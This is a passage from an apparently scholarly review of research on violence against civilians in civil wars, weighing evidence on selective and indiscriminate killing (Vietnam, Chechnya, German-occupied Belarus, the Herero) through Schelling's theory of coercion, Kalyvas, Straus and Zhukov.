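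Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while the Marines in the other placed small units in villages, worked with local police and put more effort into development, including schools and medical care. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Vietcong attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This is about the closest the study comes to comparing selective and indiscriminate force, but because the Marines also did more development work, their better results can't be credited to careful targeting alone.

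### Fewer attacks after shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's study of Chechnya found the opposite. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian forces fighting separatist and Islamist rebels there shelled the surrounding villages from two bases. The base at Shali fired 71 per cent of the strikes, following a doctrine of firing at random times, without any sign of the enemy, to make movement dangerous. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from the other base, Khankala, to drunken soldiers and accidents. He reasoned that if these factors decided which villages were hit, shelled and unshelled villages should otherwise be much alike.

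He recorded 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people, and paired each shelled village with a similar one that had escaped. The pairs resembled each other in population, poverty, terrain and other respects, including the number of rebel attacks and Russian sweep operations in the previous ninety days. He then counted rebel attacks over the next ninety days:

| | Average attacks in the 90 days before | Average attacks in the 90 days after |
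|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks per village fell by about 0.5 more in shelled villages than in those that were not shelled, a difference equal to 24 per cent of the shelled villages' earlier level. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a margin of error from 28 to 136. Strikes that killed people did not provoke more attacks than strikes that killed nobody, and if anything provoked fewer. He also found no increase in attacks in neighbouring villages, which would have suggested that the rebels had simply moved there.

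*The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether the shelling was really random, given how the US Army fires such barrages. It also complained that Lyall's analysis lacked a theory. The first objection has some merit, since a commander may have had private reasons for choosing a village. But Lyall's analysis does not depend entirely on randomness. He matched villages on recent attacks and sweeps, so a hidden reason would bias the result only if it also predicted a fall in attacks that was not apparent in the earlier figures.

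Kocher and colleagues call Lyall's study extremely careful but object that a drop in rebel attacks may not mean a weaker rebellion. Rebels may make few attacks in a village because they are losing, or because they control it so completely that they have nobody left to attack. Lyall replies in part that Chechen rebels rarely attacked civilians and had strong customs of revenge, so they were very unlikely to leave a shelling unanswered if they could retaliate. That makes it more likely that fewer attacks meant weaker rebels, but it doesn't show which side the villagers were helping.

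The shelling may also have reduced attacks without deterring civilians. The Russians fired these barrages to make movement dangerous for rebels, and fighters who can't travel safely will attack less often whatever the villagers think. Lyall prefers the explanation that villagers blamed the rebels for drawing the shelling and pressed them to stop attacking. He has examples of such pressure from other wars, but no measurements of it in the Chechen villages.

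Lyall's results also cover only the ninety days after a shelling. Insurgents' first attack was most likely to come within two weeks, which counts against the idea that revenge was just delayed. But Lyall warns against using his figures to predict how a war will end, and he doesn't claim that shelling worked better than a more careful policy would have, because the Russians never tried one.

### Why the results differ

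Kocher and colleagues suggest that the rebels' organisation explains part of the difference. Chechen fighters mostly belonged to small bands based in their own villages, where neighbours might be able to restrain them. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so frightened villagers had little hope of changing their plans.

Rebel strength may matter too. The Chechen rebels had 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at the start of the war and only 500 to 750 by 2005. This fits Kalyvas's prediction that civilians will give in to indiscriminate violence when rebels can't protect them. But Lyall points out that the indiscriminate violence may itself have weakened the rebels.

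Zhukov (2023) argues that the effect of repression depends on how much violence the government uses. Repression provokes resistance up to a threshold, beyond which it destroys the opposition faster than the opposition can recover. Civilians then decide that supporting the rebels is the more dangerous choice, even if the government has done most of the killing. Zhukov finds evidence of such a threshold in Chechnya and in comparisons between countries. If this is right, a government that bombs a little and sees resistance grow may be tempted to bomb much more. It would also mean that the average effect researchers find for indiscriminate violence depends heavily on which wars they study.

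Evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan is also mixed. Dell and Querubin cite work by Condra and colleagues, which found that when counterinsurgent forces killed civilians, insurgent violence increased over the next six weeks to six months in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. The Iraqi result is only indirect evidence about informing. If Iraqis had responded to civilian deaths by refusing to report insurgents, the insurgents should have found it easier to attack. But attacks also depend on other things, such as how many fighters and explosives the insurgents have, so attacks could have stayed steady even if people gave fewer tips. Counting tips would be a more direct test.

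### How much confidence each claim deserves

The claim that selective killing deters collaboration deserves moderate confidence. The mechanism is simple, armed groups in very different wars have acted as if they believed in it, and contemporaries such as British officers in Ireland thought it worked. But the village and hamlet studies are much better evidence of where selective killing happens than of what it achieves. None of them has an equivalent of Dell and Querubin's rounding thresholds that would let a researcher compare people who saw a targeted killing with similar people who, by chance, did not. The size of the effect is also unclear, and Douglass's starting point was that it looked small in Vietnam.

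The evidence that indiscriminate violence can backfire is stronger. Kalyvas called this only a conjecture in 2006, despite a survey that, as Lyall notes, covers at least a hundred studies and forty-five historical cases. It is now much more than a conjecture for American bombing in South Vietnam between 1969 and 1973. Two studies using different methods both suggest that the bombing backfired, and the better one deals convincingly with the problem that planners did not choose their targets at random.

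The claim that indiscriminate killing backfires deserves much less confidence as a general rule. Chechnya is a serious counterexample, at least over three months, and the Iraqi result doesn't support the rule. Kalyvas's narrower prediction, that indiscriminate violence backfires when a rival can protect the people it hits, is more believable. Vietnam and Chechnya both fit it, but the two wars differ in too many other ways to establish it. Both armies also faced an armed opponent throughout, so neither case is direct evidence about an actor with no rival.

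## Coercion, brute force and the intention to govern

An armed group that kills an informer as a warning wants something from the people who hear about it, even if only their silence. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) worked out what this implies in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*. The book is about how states use the power to hurt, but most of the chapter's argument applies to a patrol in a village as well as to a nuclear power.

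### Coercion and brute force

Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes what you want, from coercion, which makes someone give it to you. A country that is strong enough can seize land, disarm an army, or expel or exterminate a population, and only opposing strength can stop it. Brute force doesn't depend on the other side's hopes and fears, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works through the victim's choice, so it needs a victim who has something to lose. Leaving aside revenge and cruelty for its own sake, hurting people is useful only if somebody then behaves differently to avoid more harm.

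Brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he walks. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction written mainly for military officers, stresses that coercion therefore leaves the outcome up to the person under threat. Many officers dislike this idea because they don't think of themselves as needing an enemy's cooperation, however unwilling.

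Schelling thinks that coercion is most conspicuous between very unequal powers, because the stronger one can skip the fighting and go straight to threats. He attributes Denmark's submission in the Second World War to violence that the Germans threatened and rarely had to use, and the country came through the war almost unharmed by European standards. He also retells a story from Xenophon, a Greek soldier, about a commander he fought under. The commander had already scattered the enemy's troops and occupied their land. He then burned their villages and sent prisoners into the hills to tell the other inhabitants to come down and submit, or lose their homes and crops too. He could have kept the empty land without their consent, but he wanted to rule the people who had lived there.

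Overwhelming strength can remove one reason to spare civilians, the need for their cooperation, but it does not supply a reason to harm them. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and Schelling believes that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, by bombing, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, spreading disease. It did not, and he says that it had no reason to.

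### What coercion requires

For coercion to work, the victim must expect the harm, know what the other side wants and be able to avoid the harm by complying. The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling extends the need for assurance from deterrence to every coercive threat. Rebels and strikers often hold out until they receive a credible offer of amnesty, and libraries offer forgiveness to get their books back.

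Coercion also requires that the two sides' interests not be completely opposed. If each side cared only about making the other suffer, they would go on hurting each other. Schelling sees room for coercion when the coercer cares much more about what the victim can do for him than about the victim's pain, and when doing it would hurt the victim less than the threatened harm. The formula for the villager's choice covered only the second condition. The first requires the armed group to prefer a villager who complies to a dead one, which it can do even if it loathes her.

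Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that only a war of complete extermination leaves no room for such a bargain. In any other war, even bitter enemies who share no values have some outcome that both want to avoid. Two people who hate each other but sit in the same small boat both have an interest in keeping it upright.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

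Prison can serve either brute force or coercion. Schelling writes that we should measure its success by how many criminals it holds if its purpose is to keep them off the streets (incapacitation), but by how few it has to hold if its purpose is to frighten people out of committing crimes (deterrence). Prison will deter people only if they understand what would put them there.

The difference between incapacitation and deterrence matters most when the killers don't know who is guilty. Suppose an army learns that one of the twenty men in a hamlet is guiding the rebels, but can't find out which. Shooting all twenty would stop the guide as surely as shooting him alone, but it would have almost no deterrent value, because the men who stayed at home would die too.

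Incapacitation therefore gives the army a reason to make sure it targets the guilty man but no reason to spare the other nineteen, while deterrence gives it a reason to do both. The army may have other reasons to spare the nineteen, such as pity, the law, the resources needed to kill them or the value of their work, but these don't follow from the aim of stopping the guide.

The army could incapacitate all twenty men without killing them, by locking them up, moving them away or putting a fence around the hamlet. Whether it would prefer this to shooting them depends on the resources each option requires and on how much it minds killing.

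### Active help and abstention

Compliance is doing what an armed actor demands, and some demands are much greater than others. Active help means supplying something the actor needs, such as food, labour or a neighbour's name. Abstention requires people only to refrain from resisting, interfering or helping a rival. Schelling's account of coercion covers both. He argues that an actor needs people to do something, "even if only to stop or get out", unless it simply shuts them out, drives them away or kills them.

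Schelling draws a similar line between deterrence, which keeps people from starting something, and what he calls compellence, which makes them act. The two distinctions don't quite match. An army that wants villagers to stop feeding rebels asks them only to abstain, but they must change what they are doing, so the threat works more like compellence. Schelling also describes a scheme by the political scientist J. David Singer, which fits better because it separates what someone is doing now from whether the threat is meant to make him act or abstain.

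Demands for abstention are usually easier to convey. As Schelling puts it, "'Leave me alone' is simple; 'Cooperate' is inexact and open-ended." The promise to spare those who comply is also easier to believe, because people who stay at home see each day that nobody shoots them. A group that demands grain has to convince farmers that it won't return next week for the rest. Alexander Downes's review of five studies of threats between states, cited by Biddle, found that compellence succeeded only about 35 per cent of the time. There is no equally good figure for deterrence, because its successes are hard to observe.

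An actor can sometimes get people to abstain without threatening to punish anyone. One way is deterrence by denial, which Biddle explains as convincing an adversary that an attack would fail. People who stay at home because they see no chance of success have still abstained, even if they don't fear punishment.

The biggest difference between the two kinds of compliance is whether force can replace them. Schelling recalls a scene in the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything. The captain could secure the man's silence by killing him, but he needs active help, which only a living person can give.

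An actor that only wants people to refrain from something can get the same result by deterring or incapacitating them, and may choose whichever takes fewer resources or is more reliable. But an actor that wants a harvest needs people to bring it in, so it can kill them without loss only if it can replace them.

An actor that needs nothing made or done by people may still have a use for threats, because deterring unwanted acts will often take less effort than preventing them by force. British aircraft bombed the villages of Arabian tribes in the 1920s and 1930s, after warning the inhabitants to leave. According to a lecture by Air Chief Marshal Lord Portal, which Schelling draws on, the British demanded a fine and some hostages but otherwise essentially wanted the tribe to stop its raids and other misbehaviour. Portal insisted that a tribe have an alternative to being bombed and that the British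 state that alternative in the clearest terms. Although the British wanted little more than an end to the misbehaviour, they still had reason to make the bombing depend on what the tribe did.

### Four kinds of mass violence

Kalyvas makes a related distinction between violence that aims to control a population and violence that aims to get rid of it. He asks whether the actor intends to govern the people it targets, and whether one actor or several are using violence. Together the two questions give four types:

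| | The actor intends to govern the population it targets | The actor does not intend to govern it |
|---|---|---|
| One actor uses violence | State terror | Genocide and mass deportation |
| Two or more actors use violence | Civil war violence | Reciprocal extermination |

In reciprocal extermination, each side tries to destroy or drive out the other's civilians. Kalyvas's examples include the partition of India and the partisan war between Poles and Ukrainians during the Second World War. He groups mass deportation with genocide because it also eliminates a group from a territory. Unlike people displaced by ordinary wartime flight or evacuation, those deported can't return when the war ends.

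An actor that intends to govern people, and so wants their compliance, does not always choose its victims carefully. During the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 in Maoist China, some people drew lots to decide whom to name as rightists. Others left a long meeting to go to the toilet and returned to find that their colleagues had named them. The Chinese government certainly meant to go on governing these people. Kalyvas suggests that state terror can be this arbitrary because the population has no organised alternative to turn to.

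Kalyvas limits his theory to civil war violence, where at least one actor wants to govern the people it targets and a rival is competing for their help. Within that type, he studies violence meant to produce compliance. A genocide in which obedience saves nobody therefore does not contradict his claim that effective violence must be selective. For the same reason, the evidence for that claim does not show how an actor would behave if it had no interest in compliance.

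Intentions are hard to observe, so Kalyvas suggests checking whether the targets of the violence can surrender. Governments fighting civil wars often declare amnesties, and some reward rebels and their helpers for changing sides, whereas victims of genocide who surrender are only killed sooner.

A written offer is not enough to pass this test, which depends on whether people who surrender survive and whether others can see that they do. In April 1905 Lothar von Trotha, the German commander in South West Africa, issued a proclamation to the Nama people, who had rebelled. PBS's *Worse Than War* presents it as a repetition of his openly exterminationist response to the Herero, even though the part it quotes, about "The Nama who chooses not to surrender", seems to leave a way out for those who did surrender.

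The surrender test also handles some cases better than the question about governing. The tribes that the British bombed could save themselves by ending their raids, although the British demanded little of what governing usually involves. The table has no separate place for an actor that only wants people to leave it alone and doesn't want to rule or remove them. The surrender test classifies that actor's violence as coercive, as Schelling does.

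### Violence meant to destroy a group

In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2015) explains why the logic of coercion does not apply to genocide. He argues that most political violence is an attempt to change behaviour, so it assumes that the two sides will go on dealing with each other. Genocide is an attempt to end those dealings by destroying a group and its ability to pose a threat later. In an interview about the book, also titled *Making and Unmaking Nations*, Straus (2016) said that genocide "is not communicative violence." In the book, he expects genocide when perpetrators see the group as inherently dangerous, impossible to contain and impossible to win over. Someone who believes this sees no point in promising safety in return for good behaviour. This belief removes the reason to deter even when it is absurd, as it plainly is about infants.

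*Identifying Genocide and Related Forms of Mass Atrocity* (Straus 2011) lists signs that observers can look for during the killing. Perpetrators who want to destroy a group are likely to kill women and children who have taken no part in the fighting, and to wreck whatever the group needs to live in the territory, such as wells, food stocks and homes. They tend to say they can no longer live with the group. Perpetrators who say the group needs to learn a lesson, or must accept the state's authority, are more likely to be using coercion.

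Straus applies these signs to Darfur in 2003–05 and to Kenya after its 2007 election. In Darfur, Sudanese forces and allied militias attacked non-Arab villages across the region, poisoned wells and spoke of removing non-Arabs permanently. He gives a civilian death toll of 200,000, compared with under 2,000 in Kenya. The Kenyan attackers also chose victims by ethnic group, but the conflict was over the presidency, and he finds no comparable effort to root out whole populations. Choosing victims by group therefore does not by itself show that the killers want to destroy the group.

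Straus objects to calling genocide indiscriminate, because the killers discriminate carefully between groups. It is still indiscriminate by the definition used here, since its victims die whatever they have done. But telling the groups apart usually takes a lot of information. Unless the victims all live in one area that the killers can bomb or blockade, someone has to find them and separate them from their neighbours. This usually requires control of the territory and help from local people who know who belongs to which group. Armies in civil wars often punish whole villages because they can't tell who is guilty, whereas the perpetrators of genocide may know a great deal about their victims and use this to make sure that nobody escapes.

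In *Genocide as a Category Mistake*, the historian A. Dirk Moses warns against sorting killings by the logic that drives them. He argues that treating genocide as the "crime of crimes" makes civilian deaths from bombing, blockades or sanctions less shocking. That is a good reason not to rank killings morally by their purpose. But purpose still helps predict who can escape the violence, because obedience can protect people only when the killer wants them to obey.

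### When the purposes mix

Coercion and brute force can look the same to the people who suffer them. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the deaths and burned homes might have been the same in either case. The difference is whether the Comanches could have stopped the attacks by behaving as the attackers wanted. If the attackers wanted their land, good behaviour would not have helped. Schelling adds that the motives behind such attacks are often mixed, so in some raids even the attackers may not have known which kind of violence they were using.

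The same act can also coerce one group while working as brute force against another. When the Germans began bombing London in 1940, Winston Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. The bombs put pressure on them through fear, but Schelling points out that a few casualties were not going to change Churchill's decisions. His government lost production whenever frightened workers stayed at home. Similarly, an army that scares villagers out of feeding rebels coerces the villagers, but it weakens the rebels by cutting off their food, whatever the rebels decide.

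When an armed group kills an informer both to silence him and to warn others, it incapacitates him and deters them. The warning is aimed at his neighbours, who can stay safe by keeping quiet. The surrender test seems to give the wrong answer only when it is applied to the informer, who usually can't save himself once the group has caught him. If the group stopped caring about deterrence, it would still have a reason to kill him, but no reason to explain his death to the neighbours or to reassure those who had kept quiet.

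An actor may also destroy one group to frighten another. Kalyvas notes that scholars disagree about whether the Indonesian government killed thousands of Communists to intimidate people or to exterminate the Communists. In occupied Poland, the Nazis wanted to exterminate the elites and to control and exploit everyone else. In such cases, the surrender test has to be applied to each group separately. Needing one group's compliance gives an actor no reason to spare another group, unless killing the second group would make the first think that obedience won't protect them either. The number of dead isn't enough to determine whether the violence was meant to coerce or to exterminate. Schelling, for example, describes the bombing of Hiroshima as coercion whose target was "the survivors in Tokyo".

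The purpose of violence can also change. Schelling says that Genghis Khan at first killed the people he defeated because he believed they could never become friends and would always be a danger. Later he forced captive women, children and old men to march in front of his army so that his enemies would have to kill them first.

A reprisal can begin as coercion and end as extermination. Kalyvas allows that a campaign to regain control of rebel areas may degenerate into genocide. This can happen when the authorities stop believing that threats work. Discussing the American campaigns, Schelling mentions that officials might despair of making people behave, find that they could not confine them, and decide to kill them all. Straus, drawing on the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, expects perpetrators of genocide to point to earlier, smaller acts of repression that failed. Their aim throughout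 may be to stop the group from being a threat, but they no longer expect to achieve it through the group's own choices.

Outsiders find it hard to tell when such a change has happened. Straus warns that by the time an intention to destroy a group is clear, much of the killing may already be over. The victims face the same difficulty. Those who decide too early that surrender won't save them may fight or flee when they could have lived by giving in, while those who decide too late may surrender and be killed.

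## What armed actors do when they need civilians less

An actor that needs people's compliance has a reason to let them stay safe by complying. If that reason restrains armed groups, they should choose their victims less carefully when they need less from civilians. Researchers can test this in civil wars because armed groups feed, pay and arm themselves in different ways. Some live off nearby villages, while others have diamonds, a foreign sponsor or a railway that brings supplies from home.

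Outside supplies rarely make an armed group fully independent of civilians. A group can get food and rifles from elsewhere, but Zhukov (2017), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, points out that outside supplies cannot replace what local informants know. Researchers therefore compare groups that need civilians a great deal with groups that need them somewhat less.

### Rebels with mines or drug money

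The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, in *Inside Rebellion* (2007), compared four rebel movements in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. He found that movements that started out poor tended to kill selectively, while those that started out rich killed more indiscriminately. Uganda's National Resistance Army had little money and treated villagers with restraint. Renamo, which Rhodesia and then South Africa sponsored in Mozambique, became notorious for its brutality. In Peru, Weinstein contrasted the main body of Shining Path with its branch in the Upper Huallaga valley, which lived off the coca trade.

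Shining Path doesn't fit the pattern well. Peru's truth commission held the movement responsible for 54 per cent of the deaths reported to it, so its violence, though perhaps selective, was extensive. Weinstein also compared civil wars since 1945 and found more deaths where rebels had contraband or foreign backing. But he had to count combat deaths because he lacked figures on civilians killed by rebels, and rich groups may simply fight bigger battles.

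His explanation is mainly about recruits. A poor movement can offer only a cause and the hope of a better future, so it attracts committed people who police one another. A rich one can pay, so it attracts people who want the money and are hard to control. If this is right, a rich group that controlled its fighters should treat civilians well, even though it hardly needed them.

Sierra Leone's civil war provides better evidence on this point. For *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (2006), Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all five factions in 2003, a little over a year after the war ended. Each described how his or her unit had behaved in one randomly chosen period, including whether it took food by force and whether a fighter who raped or stole from a civilian would have been punished. The researchers combined eight such answers into an index of abuse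 and compared groups of fighters who had served in the same faction and area at the same time.

A unit's internal discipline was the best predictor of how abusive it was towards civilians. Units that punished drunkenness or theft from comrades were much less abusive. Ethnically mixed units and those that had recruited with promises of money or diamonds were more abusive. The full set of characteristics accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the index of abuse. Diamond wealth in the area generally made no difference, and neither did fighting close to home once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

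The index measures what units permitted, not how many people they killed, because a war crimes court was operating and direct questions would have frightened respondents. Discipline towards comrades and discipline towards civilians may also be nearly the same thing. When the researchers removed the questions about punishment from the index, its link with internal discipline remained but was less than half as strong.

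Weak supervision seems to have mattered in conventional armies too. In Italy between 1943 and 1945, collective killings of civilians became ten times as likely in places on the German side when a front line became active within forty kilometres. Killings of selected individuals did not increase. The rise in collective killings was concentrated far from divisional headquarters, whose duties included policing the soldiers.

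The result for diamonds may be weak evidence about dependence on civilians, because mining requires workers. *Revisiting Opportunism in Civil Conflict*, which covers more than fifty rebel groups between 1990 and 2003, uses this point to challenge the usual view of mineral wealth. It found that the odds of a group providing health care were more than four times higher if it extracted natural resources, and it argues that rebels provide this care to keep their workforce alive.

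Early comparisons between rebel groups found no link between natural resources and the mistreatment of civilians. When researchers repeated one with better data, which distinguished smuggling from extortion and followed each group over time, they found a consistent link. A group can look after the people who work for it and brutalise others, so this link need not contradict the finding about health care. Inkstick's *Rebels with a Business Cause Part II* describes research by Mario Krauser in the Democratic Republic of Congo that suggests groups can do both. Once a mine starts paying rebels for protection, violence becomes 35 per cent less likely within 25 miles of it and 76 per cent more likely in a ring farther out. The mine relies mainly on people nearby to keep it running. Some of the violence in the ring may come from rivals trying to reach the mine.

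### Sponsors and outside audiences

Foreign money should reduce armed groups' dependence on civilians more than a mine does, because it requires no local labor. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue that it greatly reduces rebels' incentive to win people over, since they no longer have to collect so much from them. But a sponsor can attach conditions. The researchers expected democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies to care more about atrocities than other sponsors do, and they found strong evidence that a sponsor's character influences how the rebels it supports behave.

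Outside support can even lead rebels to spare civilians. Levy, Dudley and colleagues argue in *Diplomatic Statements and the Strategic Use of Terrorism in Civil Wars* that rebels who expect foreign help switch from civilian to military targets to get it, and that the help then makes attacks on soldiers easier. They found support for this in a dataset of United Nations resolutions and in the history of South Africa. However, rebels with foreign backing, whether from states or other organisations, tend to carry out deadlier terrorism. Outside support can therefore reduce or increase violence against civilians, and much seems to depend on what the backers will tolerate.

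Stanton, in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, extends this reasoning to governments and to armed groups' relations with audiences that give them no money. She looked for four severe forms of violence in civil wars between 1989 and 2010: massacres, the burning of homes and crops, the bombing of civilian targets and permanent expulsion. Of 103 rebel groups, 41.8 per cent did none of these things, and neither did 49 per cent of governments. Restraint takes effort because commanders must train soldiers to tell civilians from fighters and punish those who abuse civilians. Stanton argues that armed groups restrain themselves when they need the support of a broad public at home or abroad. Her figures suggest that mass violence is far from automatic, but they don't show that the other groups chose to be ruthless or that every restrained group was seeking an audience's support.

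An armed actor that needs nothing from its potential victims may still need something from people who would object to their deaths. During Indonesia's war in the province of Aceh, soldiers under the dictator Suharto shot Acehnese civilians at close range and left the bodies in public places as a warning. After Suharto fell in 1998, the new civilian leaders tried to rein in the army and negotiate. The main change was that the government now had to answer to voters; the Acehnese had hardly become more useful to it.

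### German reprisals in Belarus

Zhukov's study of German-occupied Belarus comes closest to a direct test, because the German army's need for civilians rose and fell within the same war. The army took food, shelter and labour from the villages, but its fuel and heavy equipment came by rail. Soviet partisans attacked German garrisons and the railway. An attack on a garrison gave the Germans a motive for revenge without making the villagers more useful to them. A derailment cut off supplies and damaged the track, which the Germans had too few railway troops to repair without local workers.

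Zhukov used archives to map nearly 8,000 German reprisals and about as many derailments, month by month, in 192 districts. After adjusting for the course of the war at the front and for earlier attacks, he found that derailments in one month reduced killings of civilians in the next by 45 per cent. Partisan attacks on garrisons increased these killings by 136 per cent, with a margin of error from 79 to 211 per cent.

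Zhukov then looked at August 1943, when partisans derailed 1,286 trains in a coordinated operation to help the Soviet army at Kursk. Planners in Moscow chose targets for their importance to the battle, without considering how the Germans might treat nearby villages. He matched 507 villages near the derailments with 507 similar villages beside the railway that had no derailments nearby. Over the next three months, reprisals fell further near the derailments than in the comparison villages, a difference of about seven deaths and 28 burned houses per village. However, the villages near the derailments had averaged about five deaths in the previous three months, compared with one in the other villages. Some of the steeper fall might therefore have happened anyway, as violence returned to its usual level.

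German officers openly discussed the value of local labour. After partisans destroyed the railway junction at Slavnoe in August 1942, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge received orders to burn every village near the line for 137 kilometres. General Johann-Georg Richert said he objected that the army would have nowhere to sleep, that the inhabitants would join the partisans and that the army needed them to clear the tracks. Kluge agreed and got the order withdrawn, but the Germans still shot a hundred people, some of whom had nothing to do with the attack. Richert gave this account at his trial for war crimes, where he had every reason to portray himself as a moderate.

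The Germans may have spared villages because they needed workers, or because derailments left them with less fuel and fewer spare troops for reprisals. Both explanations fit the figures, and Zhukov thinks both played a part but leaves it to later research to separate them. The German air force went on burning villages near derailments, which also fits both explanations. It depended less on the railway, so it had lost less of its strength and had less need of repair gangs.

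The SS killing squads also remained as harsh as ever. Their main task was to exterminate civilians, and the army's need for workers did not change that. The army's restraint was small compared with the overall harm of the occupation, during which Belarus lost about a quarter of its population. Dependence on civilians seems to have affected how many people the Germans killed in a given place and month without changing the nature of the occupation.

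Armies fighting abroad generally depend less on the local population than armies at home, and they seem to treat it worse. Zhukov reports that governments have forcibly resettled civilians in 47 per cent of campaigns against uprisings by occupied peoples since 1945, but in only 28 per cent of domestic civil wars. In a companion chapter, *On the Logistics of Violence* (2016), he argues that good roads can have the same effect, because they make it cheaper to supply an army from outside. But foreign armies may also treat civilians worse because they often know less about whom they are fighting, and because their voters at home may care less about the victims.

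### Whether Herero labour was worth preserving

In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-keeping people in what is now Namibia, rose against German rule. Some settlers called for their destruction. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, replied in a February report that this would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed the Herero to breed cattle and above all to work. He wrote that it would be enough if they were "politically dead". The historian Horst Drechsler made the report widely known in *Let Us Die Fighting*.

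Berlin gave command of the war to Lothar von Trotha, who later issued the proclamation to the Nama. After a battle at Waterberg in August, his troops drove the surviving Herero into the desert. On 2 October he ordered his soldiers to shoot any Herero man they found inside German territory and to drive women and children back. Two days later he wrote to the general staff that the governor and others with long experience in Africa wanted to negotiate because they thought the colony would need the Herero as workers. He disagreed, believing that the Herero nation had to be destroyed.

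Leutwein and Trotha faced the same shortage of workers in the same colony, but Trotha had come to win a war, while Leutwein had to live with what losing workers would do to the economy. Trotha understood the economic argument but gave it little weight. He believed that Africans respected only force, and he worried that sick prisoners would infect his men and use up their food and water. An actor's dependence on a population therefore restrains it only if its commanders care about what they would lose.

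The German government cancelled Trotha's order in December. Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* lists the reasons the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, gave the Kaiser: the order was un-Christian, could not be carried out, would harm the colony's economy and would damage Germany's reputation. The need for labour was one consideration among several, and it is impossible to tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

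It also gave the survivors very little protection. The Germans held them in camps and forced them to work on railways and other projects. By the army's own count, nearly half of the prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907. Those in charge wanted the work done but did not value the workers enough to feed and house them properly. An employer who can replace workers, or who needs them only for a short time, may find it cheaper to work them to death.

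### Yelü Chucai's argument for taxing north China

Economic arguments have sometimes persuaded rulers to spare people. Around 1230, some Mongols at the court of Ögedei, Genghis Khan's son and successor, reportedly argued that the Chinese were useless and that the Mongols should drive them off the land and turn it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser from the Khitan people, who had once ruled part of north China, answered that the khan's coming campaigns would need supplies. He said fair taxes on land, trade, salt, wine and iron could bring in half a million ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and a great deal of grain a year. Ögedei let him try. Yelü set up tax offices in ten districts, and when the revenue arrived the following year, the khan put him in charge of the administration.

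Yelü made a similar case in 1233, when the general Sübe'etei wanted to massacre the people of Kaifeng for resisting a siege. Yelü said that soldiers had fought for decades to win land and people, and asked what use the land would be without the people. When Ögedei Khan hesitated, Yelü added that the city was full of skilled craftsmen and rich families. Ögedei then limited the killing to the defeated emperor's clan.

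Igor de Rachewiltz's standard English-language study of Yelü draws on an inscription composed in Yelü's honour after his death and on the dynasty's official history. Such sources may exaggerate both the danger and his part in averting it. If the story is broadly right, the Mongols spared north China because Yelü showed them how much revenue its people could provide. They were just as powerful before he spoke and could have done without the silver. De Rachewiltz portrays Yelü as a Buddhist idealist, and Yelü probably also had moral reasons that he did not expect to persuade the khan.

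This kind of argument works only while people are worth more alive than their land is worth to someone else. It also doesn't limit how much the ruler takes from them. Later in his reign, Ögedei overrode Yelü's protests and sold the right to collect north China's taxes to a merchant who promised to double them.

### Settlers who wanted the land

The courtiers who wanted pasture needed the land but not its inhabitants. In his 2006 article *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native*, the historian Patrick Wolfe argues that many European settlers were in the same position. The rulers of some colonies needed the local people because they wanted to exploit their labour. But settlers who came to stay wanted territory above all, so the people already living on it were in the way.

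Wolfe supports this by contrasting how white Americans treated Black and Indigenous people. Enslaved people's children added to slaveholders' wealth, and the law came to count anyone with a Black ancestor as Black, which increased the population that supplied labour. Indigenous people's children added to the number of people with a claim to land, and officials tended to treat those with white ancestors as less Indian, which reduced that number.

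Wolfe calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal", so his theory does not claim that settlers always killed the people they had no use for. Governments also eliminated Indigenous people as a separate group by taking their children, converting them, or dividing communal land into private plots. These methods often replaced killing once settlers had secured the land. This broad definition of elimination makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any policy will fit if a massacre and a grant of citizenship can both count.

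Other historians object that settlers often wanted labour as well as land. Robin D. G. Kelley argues that Wolfe's contrast leaves out southern Africa, where settlers took people's land to make them work for wages. In California, an 1850 law allowed white residents to force Indigenous people to work for them. Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide*, estimates that California's Indigenous population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, through massacres, disease, hunger and forced labour. Demand for Indigenous labour did not prevent the decline, partly because settlers could seize other people to replace workers who died.

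Wolfe's account still explains why settlers wanted to get rid of people, which a lack of dependence alone does not: they wanted the land those people occupied. Where the inhabitants were also of little use to the settlers, Leutwein's and Yelü's economic argument for sparing them did not apply.

### Dependence on soldiers and officials

Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, made the more general argument in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that all rule rests on cooperation. He argued that political power "is not intrinsic to the power-holder" but comes from other people, who supply skills, labour, information and a belief in the ruler's authority. In his account, people obey out of habit, fear, a sense of duty or a lack of confidence, but obedience always involves some choice, and a ruler loses all power if enough people stop obeying.

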